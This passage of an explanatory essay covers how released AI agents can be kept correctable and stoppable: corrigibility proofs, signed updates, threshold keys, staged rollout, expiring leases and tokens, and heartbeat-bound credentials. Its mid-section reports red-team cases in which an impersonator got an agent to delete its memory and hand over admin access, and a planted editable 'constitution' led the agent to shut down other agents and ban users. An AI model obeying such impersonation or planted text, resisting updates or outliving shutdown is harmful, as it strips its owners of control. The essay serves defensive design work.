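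Weights enforce the ranking. Suppose the task can be worth anything from −10 to 10, and an irreversible step always receives the full penalty. Weights of 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. An agent that acts without approval scores −1 instead of +1 on the first objective, which lowers its total by 86 points (2 × 43). Differences in truthfulness, irreversible effects and task results could make up at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points, so the best policy is always to wait for approval.

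This result doesn't depend on how good the human's judgment is, because the agent gets its reward for deferring even when deferring turns out badly. Good outcomes require the further assumption that the human refuses any action she expects to do more harm than stopping. Nayebi proves that accepting correction and doing good on average are separate properties, so an agent can have either one without the other.

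He extends the result to tasks of many steps, to helper agents that inherit the same objectives, and to objectives that the agent has learned imperfectly. For a single step,

probability of failure ≤ C × (planning error + 4 × error in the learned objectives)

where failure means acting without approval, lying or doing something irreversible, and C shrinks as the gaps between the weights widen. The weights above give C = 7/3. If the errors in the bracket come to 0.01, the chance of failure is at most about 2.3%. If they come to 0.5, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. Larger weights widen the gaps but also magnify mistakes in the objectives they multiply.

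The proof doesn't yet apply to trained language models. It assumes an agent that comes close to maximising the weighted sum, and nobody has shown that a language model does this. It also assumes that the error in the learned objectives stays small in every possible situation. The paper's summary gives this error as mean-squared error, which is an average, but the theorem needs a limit on the largest error. A model can do well on average and still go badly wrong in rare cases. Nayebi suggests how to measure each objective in current models. He says the measures of honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens (a few thousand words), and that agents working for hours will need richer data.

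The proof has two further limits for released agents. First, its agent asks before every action, so the purchasing manager would have to approve each box of screws, which defeats much of the purpose of releasing the agent. Second, the guarantee covers only an agent that still has its five objectives. Anyone who holds published weights can alter the agent, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can then decide whether it will ever violate those objectives, although checks over a limited number of steps remain practical.

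*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) comes closer to real models and offers a method for rewriting a goal so that the agent accepts updates to it. In one experiment, three language models wrote code to pass a series of tests while a monitor watched for cheating. When instructed to pursue the rewritten goal, the models didn't try to avoid being shut down for cheating. This shows that the models can follow such a goal when told to, but not whether training can make it last.

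### A small target that repairs itself

One reason to start by training an agent to accept correction is that this looks easier than giving it good values. Full alignment requires the developer to get right everything the agent might ever weigh up. If the agent reliably accepts correction, the developer can fix the rest later, so acceptance is most of what has to be right the first time.

Christiano went further and argued that corrigibility tends to repair itself. *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, a critical essay from December 2025, quotes his reasoning. An agent that knows its overseer's preferences only roughly still knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better, so it helps to bring that about. On this argument, developers only have to get close enough to corrigibility, as a ball released anywhere in a basin rolls to the bottom. Max Harms,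 another alignment researcher, makes a similar claim for agents that are almost corrigible. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) proposes training a model to want only corrigibility. Its training text replaces the word with an invented one, "anapartistic", because models associate "corrigibility" with distractions such as balancing the concerns of many stakeholders.

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* argues that a small target is not necessarily easy to hit. Solving hard problems means finding ways round obstacles, and a programmer's restriction is another obstacle. A purchasing agent should find a new supplier when the usual one runs out, but it should not find a way round its spending limit. Training might teach the agent to tell the two apart in familiar cases but leave it with a rule that fails in new ones.

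The December essay's objection to the basin picture resembles Yudkowsky's doubt about early trials. It compares developers to a builder who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but must promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Once the lake tests have exposed the leaks, the builder can learn nothing more from them. Similarly, developers can train away every bad behaviour they see without knowing whether they have removed its cause. An agent that later reflects on its goals or redesigns itself may discover that it never endorsed obedience, and it can't warn anyone beforehand because it doesn't know either.

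One commenter asked why there couldn't be a middle stage, in which the agent notices its goals shifting and reports it. People who lose their religion, for example, often do so gradually, and a pastor might hear about their doubts. The author agreed that this could sometimes work, but expects many such changes to be too fast or too messy to catch.

The ship comparison is convincing about what tests can certify, but it gives much weaker support to the essay's conclusion that this path is "near guaranteed to fail". That conclusion rests on the author's attempts to list flaws that tests would miss, and the author concedes that this exercise could overestimate the risk. The shift is also smaller for an agent that buys glue than for one that redesigns itself.

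Even if a mostly corrigible agent tends to become more corrigible, it needs outside help to do so. In Christiano's version, the agent helps its overseer improve it, so someone has to receive its reports and be able to change it. An agent's willingness to be corrected therefore makes a repair channel more valuable but can't replace one.

### When the rightful overseers are gone

Willingness also raises the question of whom the agent should obey, since a thief who steals a model's weights could benefit from its cooperation. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets out how the company wants the model to behave. It says that if Claude has strong evidence that somebody has stolen its weights or is training it without authority, it should withdraw its help and become passive. The same applies if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Even then,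 Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining.

Anthropic's reason is that it doesn't want to train Claude to engage in those behaviours under any circumstances, or to let Claude's opinion of its overseers justify them. It also wants Claude to keep its commitment even when Claude is confident in its own judgment. This deliberately departs from the off-switch game, in which an agent stops deferring once it is sure enough.

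Trained passivity resembles a dead-man switch inside the model, because the model stops working when legitimate authority disappears. It could make a stolen model less useful without anyone having to reach it. But a thief can retrain the model, and the constitution tells Claude not to resist retraining. The agent also has to recognise that legitimate authority is gone. A thief may pose as the rightful owner, and a prankster may stop a properly supervised agent from working by persuading it that its overseers have been overthrown. In Perez's case, a borrowed display name was enough to make an agent obey a stranger. A signed message, checked by the program around the model, would be much harder to fake.

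## The view that released agents should accept signed updates

A signed message can carry a correction as well as an order to stop. On this view, a released agent should keep accepting corrections for as long as it runs, much as phones and cars accept software updates, because stopping the agent also ends everything it was doing well.

Once the furniture maker knows that its stock database hides deliveries, it can add a rule requiring the purchasing agent to check open orders before buying, without interrupting deliveries of screws and packaging. If the agent's vendor supplies ten thousand workshops, a fault found at one can also be fixed at the others, including those that haven't noticed a problem yet. Front-loading can't do this, since nobody knew about the fault at release.

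Stopping an agent also does not settle when it may start again. Perez found that none of the forty governance instruments he surveyed fully explains when a halted system may resume. In June 2026, Anthropic's halted public model came back once a new filter blocked the bypass.

### What an update can change

An update can change an agent's instructions, permissions, tools or weights. How far each change can correct a wrong aim depends on where the aim comes from. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) had twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to break six agents. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to chat, email and a computer's files. Their paper, *Agents of Chaos*, distinguishes what the model's provider controls, mainly training, from what the agent's owner controls, mainly instruction files, tool permissions and settings.

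Instructions are the easiest part of an agent to change. In OpenClaw they are text files that the program shows the model at every turn, so a new aim takes effect almost at once. The furniture maker can replace "keep the shelves full" with "hold two weeks' stock". This fixes a badly worded aim, provided the model follows its instructions, but it may do little about a tendency that comes from the provider. When a researcher asked an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 about the jailing of the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, its answer broke off with an unknown error. Shapira and colleagues treat this as an example of the provider's values, and it isn't clear that an owner could fix it by editing a file.

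Permissions limit what an agent can do without changing its aim. For example, an agent that aims to keep a shop's shelves full can't overfill them with glue if the wholesaler rejects any glue order above ten litres. Unlike an instruction, this limit holds even if the model ignores it.

New tools can fix faults that have nothing to do with an agent's aims. In two cases, an agent lacked a tool it needed, and better instructions wouldn't have helped much. One of the agents, Ash, announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, then answered the next person who wrote, because it had no way to mute anyone. Another agent had no tool for deleting an email, so it disabled its whole email program instead.

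If training has given the model the wrong aim, only new weights can remove it. Weights are also the hardest part to update well, because the developer has to retrain the model and tests may not show whether the wrong aim is gone. Meanwhile, the other changes can contain the damage. Anthropic's filter did this in June by screening requests to the model without changing the model itself.

### How a secure update system works

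A plain signature doesn't stop an attacker from resending an old update whose signature is still valid, withholding new updates, or using one stolen key to forge any update. The Update Framework, a public specification for software updaters, protects against most of these attacks. Work on it began in 2009 and built on research by Justin Cappos and Justin Samuel, who had found security flaws in all the popular programs for installing software on Linux.

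The specification divides the signing among four roles, each with its own keys:

- The root role signs the list of keys that the recipient should trust for every role, including its own. Its private keys stay offline, and the software ships with the matching public keys.
- The targets role signs the list of approved files. For each file it gives the size and a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character.
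- The snapshot role signs the current version numbers of those lists, so that nobody can combine old and new ones.
- The timestamp role signs a short notice, at frequent intervals, that identifies the latest snapshot. An automated service does this, so its key has to be online, but a thief who steals it can do little harm.

The recipient, which for an agent would be an updater program, then works through these checks:

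1. It notes the time and loads the root list it already trusts.
2. It looks for newer root lists, one version at a time. It accepts version 8 only if enough of the keys in version 7 have signed it, and enough of the keys in version 8 as well. An agent that has been offline for a year can therefore catch up through every change of keys.
3. It downloads the timestamp notice and checks the signature, the version number and the expiry date.
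4. It downloads the snapshot, compares it with the hash in the notice, and repeats the other checks.
5. It does the same for the list of approved files.
6. It downloads the update itself, checks the size and hash, and only then passes it on for installation.

The version numbers prevent a return to old software. Last year's purchasing agent still has a valid signature and may have a weakness that the vendor has since fixed, but the updater rejects any list with a lower version number than the one it holds. An attacker who has stolen keys could exploit this rule by issuing a very high number, which would make every genuine update look old. The updater therefore discards its stored timestamp and snapshot numbers when the root role replaces those keys.

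Expiry dates let an agent's updater detect when somebody has cut it off from new updates. Suppose each timestamp notice is valid for 24 hours. If an attacker keeps resending Monday's notice, it expires on Tuesday, and the updater reports a possible "freeze attack". An attacker who controls the connection can still block the new version. The specification leaves the response to whoever runs the software, so an agent's developer has to decide whether the agent should keep working when it can't confirm that it is up to date.

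*Why does it need to be so TUF?*, an essay from the software-signing project Sigstore, calls this constant re-signing "by far the most controversial part" of the framework because it guards against a fairly narrow threat. The threat is wider for agents, because an agent that prefers its current aim has a reason to avoid an update that would change it.

Uptane adapts the framework to vehicles, which contain many small computers and may be offline for long periods. It uses two stores. People control the image repository, which holds the approved software and changes fairly rarely. An automated director looks up each vehicle and signs a list of what it should install. The vehicle's main computer accepts an image only if its records in the two stores match. An intruder who takes over the director can therefore choose only among approved images, and a release counter on each image stops them from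 choosing an old one. Smaller computers may check only the director's list, which gives them less protection.

The same division would suit a vendor of purchasing agents. Staff would approve instruction files and weights for the image repository, and the director would decide which of them each workshop gets. Uptane also requires each computer to send a signed report of the software it is running and any attack it has detected. Without such reports, a vendor doesn't know how many agents have installed a published repair.

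### Three keys out of five

Any role can require signatures from several keys. Suppose the vendor gives five people a key each, and the updater accepts an order with any three signatures. A forger has to steal at least three keys. If thieves obtain each key with probability 1%, independently of the others, the chance of a forged order is

10 × 0.01³ × 0.99² + 5 × 0.01⁴ × 0.99 + 0.01⁵ ≈ 0.00001

or about 1 in 100,000. The three terms cover the theft of exactly three, four and five keys, and the 10 is the number of ways to pick three keys out of five. With a single key the chance is 1 in 100.

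The vendor also has to be able to send a genuine order. If each holder is unavailable 5% of the time, an order fails when at least three of the five are away at once:

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12% of the time, against 5% for a single holder. Three out of five is thus better than one key on both counts. Requiring all five would make forgery almost impossible but would block more than a fifth of genuine orders.

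| Signatures needed | Chance of a forged order | Chance that a genuine order fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1 in 100 | 5% |
| 2 of 5 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% |
| 5 of 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 23% |

A vendor can require more signatures for some commands than for others. A forged stop would halt a workshop's purchases for a few days, while a forged update could make the agent buy for somebody else. The vendor could reasonably accept two signatures for a stop, which has to get through quickly, and require three for an update.

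These figures depend heavily on the thefts being independent. If all five holders keep their keys in the same safe, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a burglar empties it, the chance of a forged order is about 1 in 1,000 again, however many signatures the updater requires. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, apply a similar test to the parties who approve a new version of an agent. They judge independence by who ultimately controls each approver, not by name, so five administrators who all take orders from one manager would count as one approver.

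A thief who collects enough root keys can approve any software. The Update Framework describes safe recovery from this as "nearly impossible", because the affected machines may already be running the thief's software. A repair channel therefore gives its keyholders, or anyone who steals their keys, more power over the agents than a stop channel would.

### Who checks the order

An agent can check that an order is genuine, or software beneath it can do so before the order reaches the model. Perez cites a case from the experiment by Shapira and colleagues in which an agent obeyed a stranger using someone else's display name. The case is good evidence for leaving the check to the software.

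The agent was Ash, and its owner used the name Chris on the chat service Discord. A researcher who wasn't the owner changed their display name to Chris and asked for privileged actions in a channel where Ash was already suspicious. Ash refused because the researcher's permanent Discord user ID didn't match the owner's. The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name, where Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and judged the researcher's identity by name and tone. Ash complied with requests to shut down, to delete the files that held its memory, character and tool settings, and to reassign administrative access.

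Ash made the right check once but failed the second time because nothing required it to check again. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's permanent ID into the agent's instructions, but they note that this works only on Discord. It also still relies on the model to compare the IDs. A program beneath the model could compare them on every message, and if it checked a signature instead of an ID, the same test would work on any platform.

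Another of their cases amounts to an unsigned update channel. A researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in its memory file. The document was on a website where the researcher could keep editing it. The researcher added holidays with special rules, including a "Security Test Day" on which Ash was to get other agents to shut down. When reminded of the date, Ash tried to do so. It also removed people from the server because the document listed them as banned, and it shared the link with other agents. An updater that accepted only signed instruction files would have rejected these edits, but it couldn't have stopped Ash from reading the page as ordinary text and acting on it.

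OpenClaw also lets agents edit their own instruction files, so an agent can undo a correction, either on its own or because a stranger persuades it to. Zhu and Wang design their system for agents that rewrite themselves. They write that an assurance of good behaviour from the agent's own program is "insufficient", and they put the controls where the agent can't reach them. A protected ledger records which version is current and what it may spend, and a separate program, the broker, checks the ledger before each protected action.

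If an updater starts the new purchasing agent and then crashes before retiring the old one, both can order glue. In Zhu and Wang's design, a single ledger entry retires the old agent and activates the new one. If an agent with a budget of 100 splits into two, the two share what is left of the 100. Their prototype gave the expected answer in all 64 runs of 32 test decisions, but it did not check real cryptographic signatures, and the proofs cover only actions that pass through the broker.

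An updater that checks updates beneath the agent can deliver a new instruction, but it can't make the model follow it. The check also depends on whoever owns the machine. Uptane's designers don't try to prevent physical tampering, and they accept that a car owner may replace the manufacturer's computers. The owner of a machine that runs published weights has at least as much freedom. Signed updates therefore give a developer little control over owners who don't want them, though they protect owners who do from impostors.

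### When the genuine update is wrong

A genuine update can be wrong, as the commands that ended the Viking 1 mission were. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its software on customers' Windows computers. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that it affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But many of the affected devices belonged to large organisations.

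CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to several mistakes that coincided. The tool that checked updates before release expected 21 inputs, but the program on customers' machines received only 20. When the update called for the 21st, the program read past the end of its list and crashed the computer. No test had covered an update that used the 21st input. According to the company's preliminary review, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, staff released the update because tests in March had gone well, earlier updates of the same type had worked, and they trusted the checking tool.

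A crashed computer can't fetch a corrected file, so Microsoft had to publish instructions for repairs by hand. Many machines were running again within hours, but it took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations to come back, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). An agent's vendor can prepare for this by keeping the updater separate from the agent, so a broken agent can still receive a repair, and by storing the last version that worked. Uptane recommends such a backup for computers that must overwrite their software to update it.

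The keyholders can return the agent to that version without breaking the rule against old software by signing the old contents again under a new, higher version number. The agent then accepts them as a new decision, and nobody else can order the same rollback. Zhu and Wang also count an agent restored to earlier code as a new version, which doesn't get back money that its predecessor has spent or permissions that the owner has withdrawn.

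The main reply to the CrowdStrike case is staged rollout, which the company adopted afterwards. A new update goes to a small trial group, then to progressively larger groups of customers, and staff withdraw it if problems appear, according to the company's report, quoted in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* adds that customers now have some control over how they receive these updates.

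Imagine that the vendor sends its new glue rule to 100 of its ten thousand workshops, then to another 1,000, then to the rest. If the rule breaks every agent, the first 100 reveal it and 9,900 workshops are spared. If it breaks only one agent in 500, the chance that at least one of the first 100 shows the fault is

1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

and for the ring of 1,000 it is about 86%. Staged rollout would very probably have contained the CrowdStrike fault, which was common and impossible to miss. It is weaker against rare faults, and weaker still against slow ones. The surplus glue, for instance, is hardly noticeable after one night and takes twelve days to fill the storeroom.

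The vendor can wait two weeks between rings, but the last workshops then run the faulty agent for another month before they get the repair. If the fault is dangerous, the vendor may have to halt those agents until the repair reaches them, or lower their spending limits. Lowering the limits needs far less testing than releasing new weights.

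## The view that an agent's authority should lapse unless renewed

Even a well-tested correction has no effect until it reaches the agent. On this view, an agent should therefore operate only while somebody keeps renewing its authority, so that it stops if the connection breaks.

Suppose the purchasing agent uses twenty helper agents, each with an account at a different supplier, and the furniture maker decides to stop them all. If a cancellation reaches each supplier with probability 95%, independently of the others, the chance that it reaches all twenty is

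0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

and on average one helper goes on buying. If the helpers' tokens expire at six o'clock, a supplier that missed the cancellation will still refuse any order after six. The company doesn't have to find out which message went astray.

A lapse is also harder to defeat on purpose. Anyone who controls the connection can block an order, but blocking a renewal only stops the agent sooner. Keeping the agent running would require a valid renewal, which only the company's private key can produce.

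*Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, an informal essay, distinguishes dead-man switches from tripwires, which fire when a monitor detects a warning sign that somebody listed in advance. A dead-man switch fires unless somebody confirms that all is well, so it can also cover dangers that nobody listed. The essay's simplest design is a mechanical timer that a person has to keep resetting, installed on the power line to a processor cluster. A commenter objected that this stops only the machines connected to the timer, so a copy of the model elsewhere would keep running.

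### Leases and tokens

Computer scientists developed the basic mechanism for the simpler problem of managing file copies. In the 1980s, workstations kept copies of files from a central server, so the system needed a way to determine when the server could safely change the originals. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) proposed giving each workstation rights over a file for a limited time.

With a ten-second lease on a file, a workstation can use its own copy for ten seconds without checking with the server, and the server won't change the file during that time without the workstation's approval. When somebody installs a new version, the server requests approval from every leaseholder. If one has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits for that lease to run out and then makes the change, without needing to find out why the machine didn't respond.

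Short leases mean shorter waits but more renewals. In Gray and Cheriton's measurements, a ten-second lease cut the checking traffic to a tenth of what it would have been had workstations asked the server every time. The server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never ended, so longer leases could reduce it only slightly further.

Clocks disagree, so the workstation treats its lease as slightly shorter than the server does:

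usable term = granted term − delivery time − allowance for clock error

If a ten-second lease takes 0.1 seconds to arrive and the allowance for clock error is half a second, the workstation can rely on the lease for 9.4 seconds. Because it stops using the lease early, a small clock error does no harm.

But the workstation enforces its own lease. Gray and Cheriton designed for crashes and lost messages, and explicitly left out machines that misbehave. An agent with a reason to keep going can't be trusted to stop when its lease expires. An access token avoids this problem because the wholesaler checks the expiry time.

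Tokens under OAuth 2.0, the usual standard, typically last between 15 minutes and an hour. South notes that a long task can outlast the agent's first token, so the agent needs a way to get another. If it can do that without anyone's approval, the expiry time hardly limits the agent, though it still limits a thief who has copied one token. South also distinguishes ending an agent's session from deleting its identity. An agent whose token has expired may still be on the login service's register, so the company has to remove it there as well.

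### Why web certificates now expire sooner

The web offers the largest test of expiry against revocation. A web certificate is a signed file stating that a public key belongs to a domain, and browsers check it when they connect. If someone steals the matching private key, the issuer can revoke the certificate, but every browser then has to learn that it was revoked.

The CA/Browser Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) cuts the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 47 by March 2029. Of the 30 certificate issuers that took part, 25 voted in favour and five abstained. The browser makers Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all voted in favour. The first reduction, to 200 days, took effect on 15 March 2026, according to Stanford University IT's *Certificates limited to 199-day expirations*.

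The ballot argues against relying on revocation on practical grounds. To check whether a certificate is still good, a browser may have to contact a third party while the page loads. These queries are slow, some time out, and the browser may give up on them. Revocation also requires somebody to report the problem and the issuer to act, which doesn't consistently happen on time even when the rules set a deadline. The ballot calls validity periods and their enforcement "incredibly reliable". The expiry date is in the certificate itself, so the browser needs only a clock to check it.

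Let's Encrypt, a large free issuer, has gone further by offering certificates that last 160 hours. McPherrin (2026) announced them in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* and gave the unreliability of revocation as a reason. The issuer has also dismantled its online service for checking revocations, according to the headline of de Wet's *45-day certificates from May, says Let's Encrypt after dismantling OCSP*.

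The web's experience carries over to agents only in part. *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* explains that Let's Encrypt chose 90 days because it was short enough to encourage automatic renewal but long enough for people to renew by hand. At six days, software does nearly all the renewing, and a renewal no longer shows that a person has approved anything. The ballot deals with this by also cutting from 398 days to 10 the time an issuer may rely on an old check that the applicant controls the domain. An agent would instead need a recent check of its behaviour, which is far harder to automate.

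Expiry dates are also easier to enforce on the web, where a few browser makers can apply them for most of the world's internet users. An agent deals with wholesalers, banks and cloud companies, each of which runs its own checks or none.

### Mines that disarm themselves

For over a century, international law has required automatic expiry for naval contact mines, which are dangerous because nobody controls them after release. Hague Convention VIII of 1907, in the text published by the US State Department, forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control. Anchored mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose.

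The 1996 *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*, usually called Amended Protocol II, adds reliability requirements for all anti-personnel mines that artillery or aircraft deliver from a distance, and for those that soldiers lay by hand outside marked areas. At most 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup, such as a battery that runs flat, so that after 120 days at most one mine in a thousand still works.

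If an army scatters 10,000 such mines, up to 1,000 may remain after a month, but no more than ten may still work after four months. If none of the 1,000 destroys itself late, the backup has to disable 99% of them. It can do this because the battery runs down even if the self-destruct timer has failed. The purchasing agent's closest equivalent to a battery is a prepaid balance, which runs out even if a wholesaler's clock is wrong or somebody keeps renewing the token by mistake.

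The protocol does not require hand-laid mines to expire if soldiers mark, fence and monitor the area and clear the mines before leaving. Expiry is thus compulsory for mines that nobody is watching, and the same reasoning would make it more important for an agent on a stranger's machine than for one on its developer's servers.

Both treaties have gaps. The Hague convention applies only in wars where every belligerent has joined it, and it let states convert older mines "as soon as possible". A legal history, *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, finds that it has never strictly applied in any war since 1907, although it has influenced customary law. Amended Protocol II came into force in December 1998 and has 106 parties, according to the United Nations, but it allowed states to defer the reliability rules for older mines by up to nine years. The protocol's figures are design standards, so they don't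 show how mines have performed in the field. Unlike a mine, an agent can ask for more time.

### Deochake's heartbeat, step by step

A credential that expires after an hour can still last too long. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) uses the motivating example of a coding assistant that gives 50 helper agents permission to change a company's software. The assistant goes wrong and its operator shuts it down, but the helpers keep publishing faulty code because their one-hour tokens are still valid. Deochake calls these helpers zombie agents.

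His protocol ties every helper's credential to a heartbeat from its parent, the agent that created it. For the purchasing agent and its helpers, the protocol works in four steps.

First, the parent creates the keys. It computes each helper's private key from a secret of its own and the helper's name, and it keeps a separate pair of keys just for heartbeats. The helper's credential contains a link to that pair:

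link = Hash(parent's public heartbeat key, helper's name)

The helper receives its own private key but none of the parent's.

Second, the parent sends heartbeats. It divides time into numbered intervals of, say, ten seconds, and in each one it signs

heartbeat = Sign(private heartbeat key, Hash(public heartbeat key, interval number))

All the helpers receive the same heartbeat, which takes up about 168 bytes.

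Third, a helper proves its authority when it wants to place an order. The wholesaler sends it a random number, and the helper signs that number together with the interval number and the heartbeat, using its private key. A thief who records this proof can't reuse it, because the wholesaler will send a different random number next time.

Fourth, the wholesaler checks four things:

1. The heartbeat is recent enough by the wholesaler's own clock.
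2. The parent's public heartbeat key confirms the signature on the heartbeat.
3. The link in the credential matches this parent and this helper.
4. The helper's public key confirms the signature on the proof.

If any check fails, it refuses the order. In the version for OAuth tokens, it first runs the ordinary check on the token, which is necessary because anyone who knows the public key and the helper's name could compute the link.

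The wholesaler needs only a clock and a stored copy of the parent's public key, so the scheme works even when the wholesaler can't reach the furniture maker. The company can stop every helper by shutting down the parent. The parent can also order helpers to finish at once by sending a special heartbeat, which is faster when the network works and the helpers cooperate. The parent can stop a single helper by leaving it out of the distribution, but only if that helper can't get the heartbeat from another one, since they all receive the same message.

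In Deochake's examples, the parent is an agent, and its operator can end its process. The owner of a released agent may not be able to end that agent's process. In that case, the heartbeat has to come from a machine the owner still controls, with the released agent as the helper.

### Where the forty seconds come from

The longest possible revocation delay is

maximum heartbeat age + interval + clock error

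Take a maximum age of 30 seconds and an interval of ten. The heartbeat carries only an interval number, so the wholesaler measures age in whole intervals and accepts a heartbeat from the current interval or the three before it. Suppose the parent signs one at exactly 12:00:00 and the company shuts the parent down a moment later. The wholesaler accepts that heartbeat for the rest of its interval and for three more, until 12:00:40:

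30 + 10 + 0 = 40 seconds

If the company acts at 12:00:09 instead, the heartbeat still lapses at 12:00:40, so the delay is 31 seconds. If the wholesaler's clock is a second slow, the wholesaler starts refusing orders a second later and the limit becomes 41 seconds. A one-hour token that the login service issued just before the decision would keep working for 3,600 seconds, 90 times the 40-second limit.

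That is the most favourable comparison. Against the five-minute certificates that Deochake also considers, the advantage is a factor of seven and a half. An ordinary token with a 40-second life would lapse just as quickly, and a wholesaler could check its expiry time offline too. But the login service would need to issue a new token to every helper at least every 40 seconds, whereas the parent signs one heartbeat for all of them. With 1,000 helpers, the heartbeats use about 17 kilobytes a second.

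In tests of the protocol, the measured delay was 39.2 seconds, just under the limit of 40. With two-second intervals, it was 7.8 seconds, just under the limit of 8. In a three-level hierarchy, the verifier rejected a helper's helper at 8.16 seconds, slightly past the 8-second limit. Deochake counts this as a pass, and the overrun may only mean that the agent's next attempt came just after the cut-off.

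He then ran five worker agents on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and killed the orchestrator that directed them. With ordinary tokens, the workers made 175 more tool calls in the 44.7 seconds before the measurement ended, and the tokens were still valid for almost another hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and none after that.

The workers made about four calls a second in both runs, so the ratio of 175 to 48 mostly reflects how long calls were counted in each run. Over a full hour, the ordinary tokens would have allowed about 14,000 calls. The heartbeat run also used tighter settings, with a limit of 20 seconds. At the recommended limit of 40 seconds, which is a short time for the person deciding to stop an agent, the workers could have made about 160 calls, nearly as many as in the run with ordinary tokens.

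Another test supports putting the check outside the model. Deochake told a worker to ignore authentication errors and keep going. With only a filter on its prompts and outputs, the worker made 20 successful calls after the shutdown. With heartbeats, all ten of its attempts failed.

This is a preprint by a single author, who works for the security company SentinelOne. He checked the proofs by hand and ran the benchmarks on one workstation, and nobody has tried the scheme across real data centres in several regions. GPT-4o-mini is also weak by current standards. That matters little for the arithmetic, since a more capable model can't make an old heartbeat recent, but it matters more for whether an agent would look for services that don't require a heartbeat.

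### Setting the interval

A wholesaler that stops receiving heartbeats can't tell whether the company has shut down the parent or the network has failed. If it allows time for a broken network to recover, it gives an agent that should have stopped the same amount of time to keep acting.

The table applies Deochake's formula to four intervals. It assumes perfect clocks, the same tolerance of three intervals, and agents that make four calls a second.

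| Interval | Maximum age | Longest delay | Calls in that time | Outage that halts working agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 32 | 6 to 8 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 30 seconds | 40 seconds | 160 | 30 to 40 seconds |
| 1 minute | 3 minutes | 4 minutes | 960 | 3 to 4 minutes |
| 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 40 minutes | 9,600 | 30 to 40 minutes |

Scattered losses are a smaller problem than outages. In a simulation of 100 helpers over 100 ten-second intervals, where the network lost 10% of heartbeats, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15% of attempts. Even that is higher than expected. A helper has to miss four heartbeats in a row, which should happen with probability

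0.1⁴ = 0.01%

The difference probably comes from helpers that missed the first heartbeat and had no older one to use. This would also explain why Deochake recorded a few false refusals at 1% loss, even though no helper in that run missed two heartbeats in a row. A deployment could avoid most of these refusals by not starting a helper until it has received a heartbeat.

How the heartbeats travel can matter more than how many get lost. Deochake also simulated helpers that forward heartbeats to each other. When each helper forwarded to three others, about 11% of the helpers were in groups that no heartbeat ever reached, so verifiers refused them throughout. Forwarding to five others solved the problem.

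To keep helpers running through an outage, the parent can sign heartbeats for future intervals and deliver them early. In the simulation, a buffer of three heartbeats cut false refusals at 10% loss to 0.01%. Deochake lists this among measures that don't weaken safety, but helpers that already hold the next 30 seconds of heartbeats can keep running for up to 70 seconds after the parent stops. He answers that the company can replace the heartbeat key, but then a message must again reach every verifier. A second delivery route reduced false refusals just as much without adding to the delay before helpers stop.

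Clock error matters most for services that have been offline for a long time. An uncorrected quartz clock drifts by about 1.7 seconds a day. After ten days, a wholesaler's server could be 17 seconds slow, which would raise the longest delay from 40 seconds to 57. A fast clock is safer because it makes heartbeats look older than they are, so the server refuses agents too early.

The right interval depends on how much damage the agent can do between renewals. Ten seconds makes sense for 50 agents that are changing a company's software. The purchasing agent orders once a night, so a daily renewal before the order would work almost as well as one every ten seconds, and the agent would keep its authority through an afternoon without internet access. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause harm, which is another reason not to choose the shortest interval available.

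### What a heartbeat leaves uncovered

Deochake is clear that his protocol doesn't detect bad behaviour. The full exposure is

time to notice the problem + revocation delay

If the furniture maker takes a week to notice the surplus glue, cutting the delay from an hour to 40 seconds shortens the total time by less than 1%. The protocol is most useful when a monitor detects a problem within seconds or minutes.

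The scheme also depends on keeping the parent's signing key secure. A thief who copies a helper's key can use it only while the parent keeps sending heartbeats. In Deochake's test, the thief and the real helper both lost access 13.2 seconds after he revoked the parent. But a thief who takes the parent's signing key can produce heartbeats indefinitely. The company then has to send a new public key to every verifier, and any verifier that is offline will keep accepting the forgeries. Deochake's answer is to keep the parent's key in a secure enclave, which makes it much harder to copy. But a program that can ask the enclave for signatures doesn't need a copy, so the company also has to be able to stop that program.

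A heartbeat also has no effect on a service that never checks for one. Deochake reports that the change takes 14 to 18 lines of code in the agent frameworks he tried, plus a check at each service. The furniture maker can add the check to its own database in an afternoon, but it can't make a wholesaler add one. South describes agents that operate websites through a browser, as a person would, and so bypass the controls on the programming interfaces that other software uses. Such an agent looks like the purchasing manager to the wholesaler, which therefore has no reason to ask for a heartbeat. A model that works only on its owner's machine presents no credentials, which is why some people want chips to require licences.

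### Who keeps the switch alive

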